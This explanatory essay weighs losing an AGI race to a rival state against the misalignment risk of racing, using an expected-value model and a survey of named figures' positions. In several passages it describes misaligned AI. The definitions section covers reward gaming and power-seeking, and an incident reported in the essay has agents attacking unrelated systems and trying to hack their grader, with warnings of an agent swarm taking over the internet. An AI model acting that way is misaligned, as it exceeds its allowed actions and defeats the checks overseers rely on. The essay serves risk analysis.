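# Is losing the AGI race to a rival state worse than the misalignment risk of racing?

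## What exactly is being compared?

The debate over an AGI race is about whether a state, usually the United States, should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before a rival, usually China, does. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Supporters of such plans fear that an authoritarian government will hold the most powerful technology ever made. Critics fear that haste makes it more likely that nobody will control AGI, whoever builds it.

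Both fears may be justified at once, and then someone has to weigh them. Deciding which outcome is worse is fairly easy but settles very little, because a policy only shifts the chances of several outcomes. Someone can consistently think human extinction far worse than defeat by China and still want to race. A small added chance of a terrible outcome may or may not be worth accepting to escape a large chance of a less bad one. The comparison therefore depends on how likely each outcome is under each policy, as well as how bad each outcome would be.

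### The terms

AGI is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Some definitions are stricter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires it to match them in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might follow AGI quickly if AI systems take over designing better AI systems and each generation produces the next one faster.

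Writers disagree about which of the two the race is for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sensibly define it as a race for whatever level of AI would give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others. In military terms, Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap*, this would require a leap in capability that is too sudden for other states to match or interrupt and that undermines a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. It is uncertain whether any AI will meet these conditions. If none does, losing the race would be much less bad, since the losers could still catch up.

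Misalignment is an AI's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour they like, and Rendall and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Many different goals would also produce the same good behaviour in training, so the developer cannot infer a system's goal from its behaviour. Because power and resources help with almost any goal, a sufficiently capable system with the wrong one might take them from people, even without malice. Here, "misaligned catastrophe" means human extinction or permanent loss of control caused by misaligned AI.

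Racing means prioritizing speed over precautions in order to reach AGI before a rival. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account, a racing state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and also tries to slow its rival's. Slowing the rival differs from avoiding rules at home because it can lower the chance of losing without loosening any domestic safety tests.

Restraint means developing AGI more slowly than possible, for the sake of safety, either alone or by agreement. It can range from a few extra months of testing to a full moratorium. A country can show restraint and still compete, since, as Katzke and Futerman point out, it can seek a general technological lead over its rival without racing to superintelligence.

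### Four outcomes on one scale

Suppose either the home side or its rival builds AGI first, and whichever does either controls its AI or does not, which gives four outcomes. Let q be the chance that the rival is first, p the chance of misaligned catastrophe if the home side is first, and r the chance of misaligned catastrophe if the rival is first.

| | Home side first | Rival first |
|---|---|---|
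| **Builder controls its AI** | worth 1; chance (1 − q)(1 − p) | worth v; chance q(1 − r) |
| **Builder does not control it** | worth 0; chance (1 − q)p | worth 0; chance qr |

Both failures get the same value because an AI that nobody controls benefits the nation that built it no more than anyone else. In the remaining cell, rival victory, the rival builds AGI first, keeps control of it and gains a decisive strategic advantage. When people argue about how bad it would be to lose, they are arguing about the value of this cell, v.

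The scale comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of AI races. The model gives a team 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a competitor's success, where e stands for enmity and v is 1 − e. A side does not care who wins if v = 1, and regards the rival's success as no better than a disaster if v = 0. *Racing to the Precipice* also mentions that e could exceed 1, making v negative, if a team hated its competitor so much that it preferred the disaster.

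The score of zero for extinction only marks where the scale starts, like the zero on a thermometer, and doesn't imply that extinction is mild. The comparison depends on where v falls between the two ends of the scale. If v is 0.8, the drop from rival victory to catastrophe is four times the drop from home victory to rival victory.

One can see this by translating from a scale that lets catastrophe go negative. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give a state 1 for winning safely, 1 − W for losing safely and −C for catastrophe, where W is the size of the winner's advantage and C can be larger than 1. Moving those numbers onto the scale used here gives

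v = 1 − W / (1 + C).

If defeat deprives a state of the whole value of victory (W = 1) and catastrophe is four times that value below zero (C = 4), then v is 0.8. As C grows, v approaches 1. Anyone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than defeat must therefore accept a v very close to 1, whatever they think of the rival's government.

The table leaves out some outcomes. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, lists different ways a race could end: something stops it, one party wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's capacity to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. Rendall and colleagues count war among the three great dangers of a race, along with defeat and loss of control, but the table has no cell for war or for a world in which nobody builds AGI for decades. An agreement that holds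 could even be the natural baseline for comparison. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of such an agreement at 1 and allows victory to be worth more, perhaps 2.

Any of these outcomes can be included by adding a term to the formula equal to the outcome's probability times its value. Leaving out war probably makes racing look better than it is. So does leaving out the chance that restraint ends with nobody building AGI, at least for people who are content with the world as it is.

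### The expected value of a policy

Multiply each outcome's value by its chance and add up. The two catastrophes contribute nothing, so what remains is

(1 − q)(1 − p) + q(1 − r)v.

The first product is the probability that the home side builds AGI first and keeps control of it. The second is the probability that the rival does so, discounted to reflect the value of that outcome. Roussel and colleagues' appendix gives the same expression if C is set to 0 and 1 − W is written as v.

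Comparing the two policies means computing expected value twice, once for racing and once for restraint. Each policy has its own q, p and r, but v is the same for both. Racing should lower q, since otherwise there is no reason to race. It probably raises p, and it may also raise r if the rival speeds up in response. The break-even risk is the chance of misaligned catastrophe at which racing and restraint have equal expected value. Above that level, restraint is better.

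It is best to interpret p and r broadly. Roussel and colleagues admit that their model stops when one side has built its AI, although the loser might go on to build another, which could also escape control. Even if the first system behaves well, a successor might not. So p should cover every catastrophe from misaligned AI that results from the home side being first, not only those the first system causes.

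Expected value is one decision rule among several. Using it requires putting a number on each of these chances, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) cites economists who think such calculations fail when the uncertainty about a catastrophe is deep enough. The rule is still the natural place to begin, if only because each side must state its assumptions to use it.

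### If racing decides who wins

Take the starkest version first. If the home side races, it is certain to win; if it holds back, the rival is certain to win. Then q is 0 under racing and 1 under restraint. Racing scores 1 − p, restraint scores (1 − r)v, and racing is better as long as

p < 1 − (1 − r)v.

Roussel and colleagues attach a 15% risk to a side that races, citing surveys of AI researchers. If r is 15% and v is 0.8, a value chosen purely for illustration, restraint scores 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 and the break-even risk is 32%. A state with these beliefs should race if doing so carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, but hold back if the chance is 35%.

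That is a startling amount of risk to accept for someone who thinks losing would forfeit only a fifth of the value of winning. Part of the explanation is r, the rival's own risk. Even a state that did not care at all who won (v = 1) would race here at any risk below 15%, because letting the rival win means accepting the rival's 15%. If r rises to 50% and v stays at 0.8, the break-even risk rises to 60%. Believing that the rival is careless therefore strengthens the case for racing, as does believing that it is cruel, and people who argue for racing don't always make clear which belief they are relying on.

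If v is 0, the break-even risk is 100%, and any risk of catastrophe short of certainty is acceptable. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials in an AI race might fall into the thinking behind the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Taken literally, the phrase puts v below 0, so racing would beat restraint even if it were sure to end in disaster. Presumably few officials believe that, but v = 0 appears again below as a standard assumption about what states want.

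### If racing only shifts the odds

Nobody can promise that racing wins or that holding back loses. Suppose instead that racing cuts the chance of the rival's being first from 30% to 10%, and that it raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 20% whichever side is first, so that p = r under both policies. The chances of the possible endings then look like this:

| | Restraint | Racing |
|---|---|---|
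| Home side's controlled success | 63% | 72% |
| Rival victory | 27% | 8% |
| Misaligned catastrophe | 10% | 20% |

At v = 0.5, racing scores 0.72 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.76 and restraint scores 0.63 + 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.765. The difference of 0.005 is too small for a government to base a policy on.

The table shows where the tie comes from. Racing lowers the chance of rival victory by 19 percentage points, but raises the chance of success for the home side by only 9 points and the chance of catastrophe by 10. Racing is therefore better only if 19 points of rival victory are worth less than 9 points of success, which means v must be below 9/19, or about 0.47. Even if two people agree about every probability, one who puts v at 0.4 should race and one who puts it at 0.6 should not.

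The break-even risk is much lower here than in the starkest case. Keep restraint as it was, let racing cut q to 10%, and ask how high the risk under racing could go before restraint did better:

| Value of rival victory (v) | Break-even risk if racing decides who wins (r = 15%) | Break-even risk if racing cuts q from 30% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 57.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 13.7% |
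| 1 | 15% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, even a state that considers the rival's success as bad as the end of humanity should refuse to race once the risk passes 30%, because restraint still leaves it a good chance of winning. The argument for tolerating large risks therefore depends heavily on the belief that holding back means certain defeat, and much less than one might expect on how bad defeat would be.

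However, only the risk that racing adds counts against it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were 50% under either policy and for either side. With v at 0.5, and q at 10% with racing and 30% with restraint as before, racing would score 0.475 and restraint 0.425. Racing would still come out ahead because restraint would do nothing to reduce the danger.

Tan derives a similar cancellation in a model of a race already under way. When catastrophe falls on both sides alike, its size does not affect either side's decision about when to deploy. So a person who thinks that AGI will very probably end in disaster has a reason for restraint only if they also think restraint would help.

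### Worse for whom?

So far v has been a single number, but it measures how bad losing is for someone, and its value depends on who that is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's interest from the claim that the nation morally ought to race, which would require its victory to be much better for the world. Writers easily shift from one claim to the other, and v can also be read in two other ways.

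"Worse" can mean worse for the nation. Realist scholars of international relations model a state as an agent that cares above all about its own survival. Katzke and Futerman adopt that model to test the case for racing under its own assumptions. Under this model, being at the total mercy of an adversary and having its population go extinct are both the worst case for a state, so the two count the same and v is 0.

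In one example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If a world in which neither builds it counts as no loss, building scores 0.9 and not building scores 0.8. The realist state therefore builds, even though doing so risks everyone's life.

The result depends heavily on v. If rival victory is worth 0.6 and China also has a 10% chance of losing control, not building now scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.91, and the recommendation flips. A conquered country may recover in time, unlike an extinct one, which suggests that zero is too low even from a narrowly national point of view. Whether 0.6 is reasonable would depend largely on the terms of defeat. The researchers who run Intelligence Rising, a simulation game about AI races, describe themselves in *Strategic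 Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) as strongly committed to Western values. They nonetheless judge that losing a race while keeping Western autonomy and values would be far better than an existential catastrophe. But a country that keeps its autonomy has not been dominated, so their judgement is about a milder defeat than the one v is meant to measure.

Losing the race can be worse for a country's leaders than for the country, because a government can lose power without the country losing much. To the people in government, that loss of power may feel like the greater part of the disaster. Roussel and colleagues note that a ruling party tries to stay in office on an electoral calendar, and that this can contradict what is rational for the nation over the long run. A forum post, *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, finds that selfish actors who value their own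 survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. Leaders who expect a victorious rival to remove them, or do something worse to them, would have a v near 0 even if most of their citizens did not.

The value of a home victory, at the other end of the scale, can also change. Whoever controls a superintelligence at home, whether a company, a project leader or a part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely. A home victory may then be worth a great deal to the few who control the system and rather little to everyone else. For a citizen who takes that possibility seriously, winning looks worse, so the gap between the two victories narrows and v goes up.

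*Worse for people alive now.* In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only what would be good for existing people, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence might stop ageing and keep their mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them an average of roughly 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone at once, it still lengthens the average life as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

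This argument supports building superintelligence at some point, but it does not show that a state should build it before a rival does. Bostrom's simple calculation compares launching now with never launching, regardless of who launches. When waiting makes the launch safer, delaying is often best in his model, though usually by less than ten years.

The calculation still has consequences for a race. If longer and healthier life is most of what is at stake for people now living, then a rival that kept control of its AI and shared the medicine would deliver most of the value, and v would be high. If the rival kept the medicine for its own citizens, v would be low for everyone else. Meanwhile the world in which nobody builds anything, which cost nothing in the realist example, is worth only 40/1,400 on this reckoning, or about 0.03. A moratorium looks close to ideal to a state that wants to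 survive and close to worthless to a person who would like to live for another thousand years. (Most people presumably want some of both.)

*Worse for the long future.* The alternative standpoint, which Bostrom calls impersonal, extends concern to all the generations that may or may not come to exist. From this standpoint, extinction means losing everything that would have followed, while defeat means losing only what the victor spoils. If the rival's order lasted two centuries and then gave way to something better, it would have taken up a tiny part of a future that might run for millions of years, and v would be close to 1. If advanced AI made that order permanent or nearly so, which writers on the subject call lock-in, most of the future's value could be lost. Then v might be almost anything, including a negative number if the permanent order were cruel enough.

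Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the same worry about the home side. A state that develops AGI recklessly might avoid catastrophe but still lock in certain values, leaving the world permanently worse than it could have been. On this view, a hasty victory may not deserve the full score of 1 either.

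## Who says that losing would be worse, and how openly do they weigh the two risks?

Americans who call for a race usually say plainly what they fear from China, but they say much less about how large a risk of misaligned catastrophe they would accept to prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it confers a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who holds that advantage, and a rival is racing or probably will. All four bear on v or q. Someone can accept them all without having considered p, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that many supporters of racing accept that there is a substantial risk of losing control.

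### From Andreessen to the AI Action Plan

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen denied the misalignment risk. His June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* dismissed killer software as something from the movies (Andreessen, 2023). He wrote that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023) and is no more likely than a toaster to decide to kill anyone. For him, "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would achieve global dominance. He argued that its government sees AI as a means of controlling its population and would spread that use around the world.

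The second claim follows almost automatically from the first. If p and r are both 0, the expected value of a policy is 1 − q + qv, and racing is right whenever it lowers q, for any v below 1. Andreessen therefore only had to show that Chinese dominance would be worse than American dominance, not that it would be terrible. His case depends on his dismissal of misalignment risk, which is weak because an AI can pursue a goal its makers did not intend without being alive or malicious. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

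The argument seems to have persuaded officials. Fortune (2023) reported Andreessen's account that once somebody mentioned China in policy conversations in Washington, people suddenly agreed that American AI companies needed to succeed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the danger of misalignment far more seriously in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he writes that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote this passage as the essence of the racing view. Their quotation ends with his question about whether democracies can stay ahead of the authoritarian powers, and omits his next question, whether they will manage to avoid destroying themselves along the way. He addresses that question in another chapter, where he calls the control of systems much smarter than people an unsolved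 technical problem. He says he is optimistic about solving it, but warns that a failure while AI is rapidly improving itself could easily be catastrophic.

Aschenbrenner grants the risk but treats it as another reason for speed. He argues that a country with a two-year lead can give up part of it to make its systems safe, while a country with a two-month lead has no margin. On this view, racing lowers p as well as q, as long as the leader does use its lead that way. The two fears then no longer conflict, so he has nothing to weigh, and he names no level of risk at which the United States should stop. He also considers a safety treaty fanciful, because any two governments alarmed enough to sign one would also see that a few months' lead might decide who dominates.

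The heads of two AI companies made related cases the same year. In *The Washington Post* that July, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked whether the United States and its allies or authoritarian governments would shape AI, and wrote that there was no third option. Those are the two cells in the table of four outcomes in which the builder keeps control. Altman knew about the other two, since a year earlier he had signed a public statement, organized by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He called for international norms with attention to safety in his op-ed, but the choice he offered readers left out the possibility that an American AI might escape control.

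Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then use the lead for military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that joined it. Amodei deliberately confined the essay to what could go well, so he said little about the risk of losing control alongside his plan to move fast. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long attempt to map the risks on the way to the future he had described. His position on China still had not softened. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his argument against giving China's AI industry "a giant boost" in the few years when he expected developers to build powerful AI.

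Between the two essays, an interviewer from ChinaTalk asked Amodei how his support for export controls fitted with years of warnings about races. He answered that he was worried about an even race. If the United States and China were level at every stage, he said, both would have good economic and military reasons to keep going, and almost nothing less than very strong evidence of danger would stop them. This is close to Aschenbrenner's reasoning that a clear lead makes it possible to slow down, so preventing the rival from catching up is also a safety measure.

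The official documents of this period are less explicit. When the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended its Manhattan Project-like programme in November 2024, it listed long-term government contracts for AI companies and top defence priority for their supplies, but attached no condition about keeping the result under control. The commission described the aim as "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which presupposes that whoever builds AGI will possess it.

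The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the ad to an argument Wang and other technology executives had made for years, that China threatens the existence of American democracy, so America must win at all costs. Read literally, "at all costs" means that v is zero or below. Wang may not have meant it literally, since he later joined Hendrycks and Schmidt in warning about "Better dead than Red" thinking. Transformer also points out that the argument benefits the people making it, which is a good reason to check it carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

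The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), says "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". It also calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. The plan therefore acknowledges something like misalignment risk, but treats it as a defect for engineers to fix and never as a reason to slow down.

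Officials sometimes meant a different race from the one v is supposed to measure. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told a summit in September 2025 that he judged American success by market share. Losing market share is far less serious than falling under a rival's domination. If defeat meant only lost market share, v would be close to 1, and hardly any added risk of catastrophe would be worth accepting to avoid it. The two ideas of winning also lead to different policies. Judging success by market share favours selling American chips abroad, including to China, whereas Amodei told the same audience that chips might be America's only remaining advantage and that the government should protect it.

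### Washington's answer to calls for a slowdown

Among senior officials, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has come closest to naming both risks. In May 2026, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he said the government's task was to find the approach with "the most innovation and the highest level of safety". The government cannot maximize both where they conflict, and a remark he made the following month suggests he would put innovation first. He told the Economic Club of New York that AI's "biggest risk" was China surpassing the United States, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

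In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, asked for a slowdown. Two days later, Trump told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) reproduces a post in which he went further. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres.

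The danger Trump recognizes in his post is that people at AI companies will do bad things, and he gives Amodei as his example. A president can discipline an executive, but even complete authority over the companies might not prevent misalignment, because executives don't intend it and may not notice it.

Trump also wrote that "[w]e are leading China, and all others" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). If so, there is less reason to hurry, because the break-even risk is much lower when the US can hold back and still have a good chance of winning. People who want to race because America is comfortably ahead need a different argument from those who want to race because China is about to win.

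On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed what Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe its safety commitments as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

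The administration's policy towards China has been mixed. Trump had just hosted Xi Jinping, and the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Yet by 2 October The Star, a Malaysian daily, was running the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The administration seems willing to exchange warnings with China but not to let an agreement determine how fast the US develops AI.

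### What Amodei now says about China

*We Must Pace the Frontier* and its sequel, from September and November 2026, probably weigh the two risks more fully than anything else a prominent supporter of staying ahead has written. In the first, Amodei argues that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly, because AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and because the incident with OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned swarm might do if it were more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

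Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that under Amodei's plan, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". He argues that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

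In the notation used here, the first ground is that r is higher than p and the second is that v is low. Few other supporters of racing separate the two, though they need different evidence. The first is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Amodei writes that similar though less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if OpenAI's incident had been its own. If American companies are that exposed, the gap between p and r may be small, and the argument then depends mostly on v being low.

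Bauschard says Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China. That isn't quite fair, because Amodei's passage on China begins with the alignment risks and discusses domination only for the case where China avoids them. Bauschard's stronger complaint is that Amodei does not explain how a lead in AI models becomes military domination when drones also require factories, minerals, energy and trained people.

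In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also objects to treating AI as a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that developers' choices change the odds and that the right ones can make the risks very small.

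That last point is sound, and the formula allows for it, since each policy has its own p. But he wants to reduce p as far as possible without giving up the lead, which is not really a trade-off between p and q. Only the belief that safe AI is impossible would justify giving up the lead. Neither remark helps a government decide what to do in the wide range between very small risks and the case where safe AI is impossible, which includes the 15% or 30% of the earlier examples.

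His own estimates suggest that the condition matters. He thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage on Anthropic's recent training delay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), so the lead is too short to provide that time. Gaining it would require lengthening the lead or persuading China to slow down as well. Amodei proposes doing both, through tighter controls on chips and talks with Beijing about safety.

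Since 2024, Amodei has changed his view of only one of the two risks. He now treats misalignment as a reason to slow down, and he thinks extra time is useful because today's models are capable enough to learn from. He says a pause made little sense in 2023. His view of a Chinese victory has hardly changed. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, notes that Amodei told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Anthropic wrote in its 2026 paper on the competition that democracies must lead, and in the scenario it wants to avoid, China has only drawn level, as ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out. Counting a tie as a defeat makes q larger than it would be if only a Chinese lead counted.

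Amodei's proposal met objections from both directions. China's commerce ministry condemned it, and Stan (2026) summarizes the objection in the headline *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Some people in China's AI industry fear that an American company will win. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in a blog post translated by Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He feared a future in which a few companies keep the best systems and everyone else has only weak ones. Liu does not speak for his government, but v has a Chinese counterpart that may be just as low.

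| Statement | How bad is rival victory? (v) | Who is likely to be first? (q) | How likely is misaligned catastrophe? (p and r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | Population control spreads worldwide | Open | Not a real possibility |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The free world may not survive | China is still a contender | Serious, but a long lead reduces it |
| Altman, 2024 | Authoritarians cement their power | America leads, with no guarantee | No mention in the choice he poses |
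| Amodei, 2024 | Authoritarians gain the upper hand | Depends on chips and speed | Mostly left for another essay |
| Congressional commission, 2024 | Taken for granted | Taken for granted | No mention in the recommendation |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Loss of economic and military benefits | Open | A problem for research |
| Trump, September 2026 | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" | America leads | A strong president is enough |
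| Amodei, autumn 2026 | Military domination of democracies | America leads by a year at most, usually | Serious, and higher if China is first |

The entries for v are all descriptions, so before using any of them in a comparison, a reader would have to decide how much worse that outcome is than home victory and how much better it is than extinction.

### Those who say nobody would win

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered *Machines of Loving Grace* within weeks, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that a race to AGI is a suicide race, which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, because researchers are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. On this view p and r are both close to 1, so almost certainly neither state wins, and a government has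 little reason to worry about v.

Even a very high risk counts against racing only if restraint would reduce it. Suppose p and r are both 95%, v is 0.5, and the rival is certain to build AGI if the home side holds back. Racing then scores 0.05 and holding back scores 0.025, so racing is still better, though both scores are very low. Tegmark's conclusion depends on another possible outcome, in which nobody builds AGI. If that outcome is worth 0.8 (an illustrative figure), restraint scores higher than racing if it has more than about a 3% chance of producing it. But if p and r were 15%, racing would score 0.85, and restraint would score lower even if it were certain to keep everyone from building AGI.

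Tegmark describes a way to reach that outcome. Each government would impose safety standards on its own AI companies, as governments already do for makers of medicines and aircraft. He thinks neither would need to trust the other much, because neither wants to lose power to a machine. Both could keep developing what he calls tool AI, systems that people can control and that do particular jobs well. He therefore rejects the idea that a country must either race or fall behind in everything. But his plan depends on China's government sharing his view of the danger, or coming to share it.

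Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more categorical. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever country built it. They say that developers train AI systems but cannot choose the aims that result, and that most of the aims a superintelligence might end up with would leave no room for people.

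Like Andreessen, who put the risk at the opposite extreme, Yudkowsky and Soares don't need a value for v. They are open about the dangers of their alternative. They want an international ban on gathering computing power for AI above a set limit, and they want governments to be ready to destroy a data centre that breaks it, even at the risk of war. They too are comparing two outcomes, war and extinction, and they state which they would choose. Their book gives reasons to think a 20% risk estimate is too low, but it offers less help to someone who still holds that estimate.

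People can oppose racing on much weaker assumptions. Rendall and colleagues take the danger of defeat seriously but still oppose a race, partly because China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence and an American push might provoke it to start. They recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with others.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants to stop first, but has a fallback. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disputes Amodei's view of how much time safety needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than America's lead can provide, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate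 a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China", so he too would accept some additional risk of catastrophe to avoid losing.

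## How much worse would a world led by an authoritarian rival's AGI be?

The extra risk of catastrophe that Lifland or anyone else should accept to avoid losing depends on v, the value of a rival victory. Nobody can measure v, and hardly anyone has assigned it a number (the pseudonymous writer niplav, whose calculation comes later, uses 0.8). But we can work out what someone must believe to put v near 0, near 1 or outside that range.

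Judged over the long-term future, v is low only if the victor's rule is both very bad and lasting, so much of the argument is about whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent.

### Why dictatorships have ended so far

The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population, but ruled for only four years. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three ways such regimes have fallen: foreign enemies defeated them, opponents at home brought them down, or a dictator died or stepped down and the successors loosened the system. No oppressive regime has yet withstood all three for much more than a century without changing.

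A rival with a decisive strategic advantage would have no foreign enemy able to defeat it. At home, the greatest threat to dictators has long been a coup by members of the elite, although Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that popular revolt is a growing threat. According to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, whose data run to 2012, coups accounted for up to half of all removals of autocrats in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10% more recently. The share of removals due to revolts rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War.

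Both routes depend heavily on soldiers. Plotters need troops who will follow them, and protesters are much more likely to succeed if troops refuse to fire on the crowd. A ruler with autonomous weapons would have less to fear from either group, and automated surveillance could expose conspirators before they found allies.

The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts. He examined the problem in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, and published some highlights on Econlib (2005). The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. To prevent such changes, a regime must raise successors who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, the regime will fall dangerously behind unless it lets its successors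 learn from them, and what the successors see abroad tends to weaken their belief.

Caplan concluded that the great technological danger was anything that helped solve the succession problem, and that the great political danger was movement towards world government. A rival victory could bring both. The winner would have no competitor to fall behind, so it would lose little by shutting out foreign influences, and its AI systems would not grow old.

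Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) how AGI could make succession irrelevant. A ruler could record detailed goals in an AI system and keep many identical copies in different places. Error-correcting software, of the kind that already protects digital files, would compare the copies and repair any that had changed. If such systems ran the institutions of a state that nobody could challenge, Finnveden and his co-authors think those institutions could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

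This argument is about what is technically feasible, and it assumes that somebody has learned to make an AI pursue the goals its maker intends. We can assume that here because v refers only to worlds in which the rival keeps control of its AI, though in most discussions of AI it is a large assumption.

### How likely is permanent tyranny?

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He repeated the figure on Econlib (2008), where he told readers not to lose sleep over it. 80,000 Hours makes a rougher calculation for the next century. It assumes a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that a leader or group then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds, for a total probability of about 0.3%.

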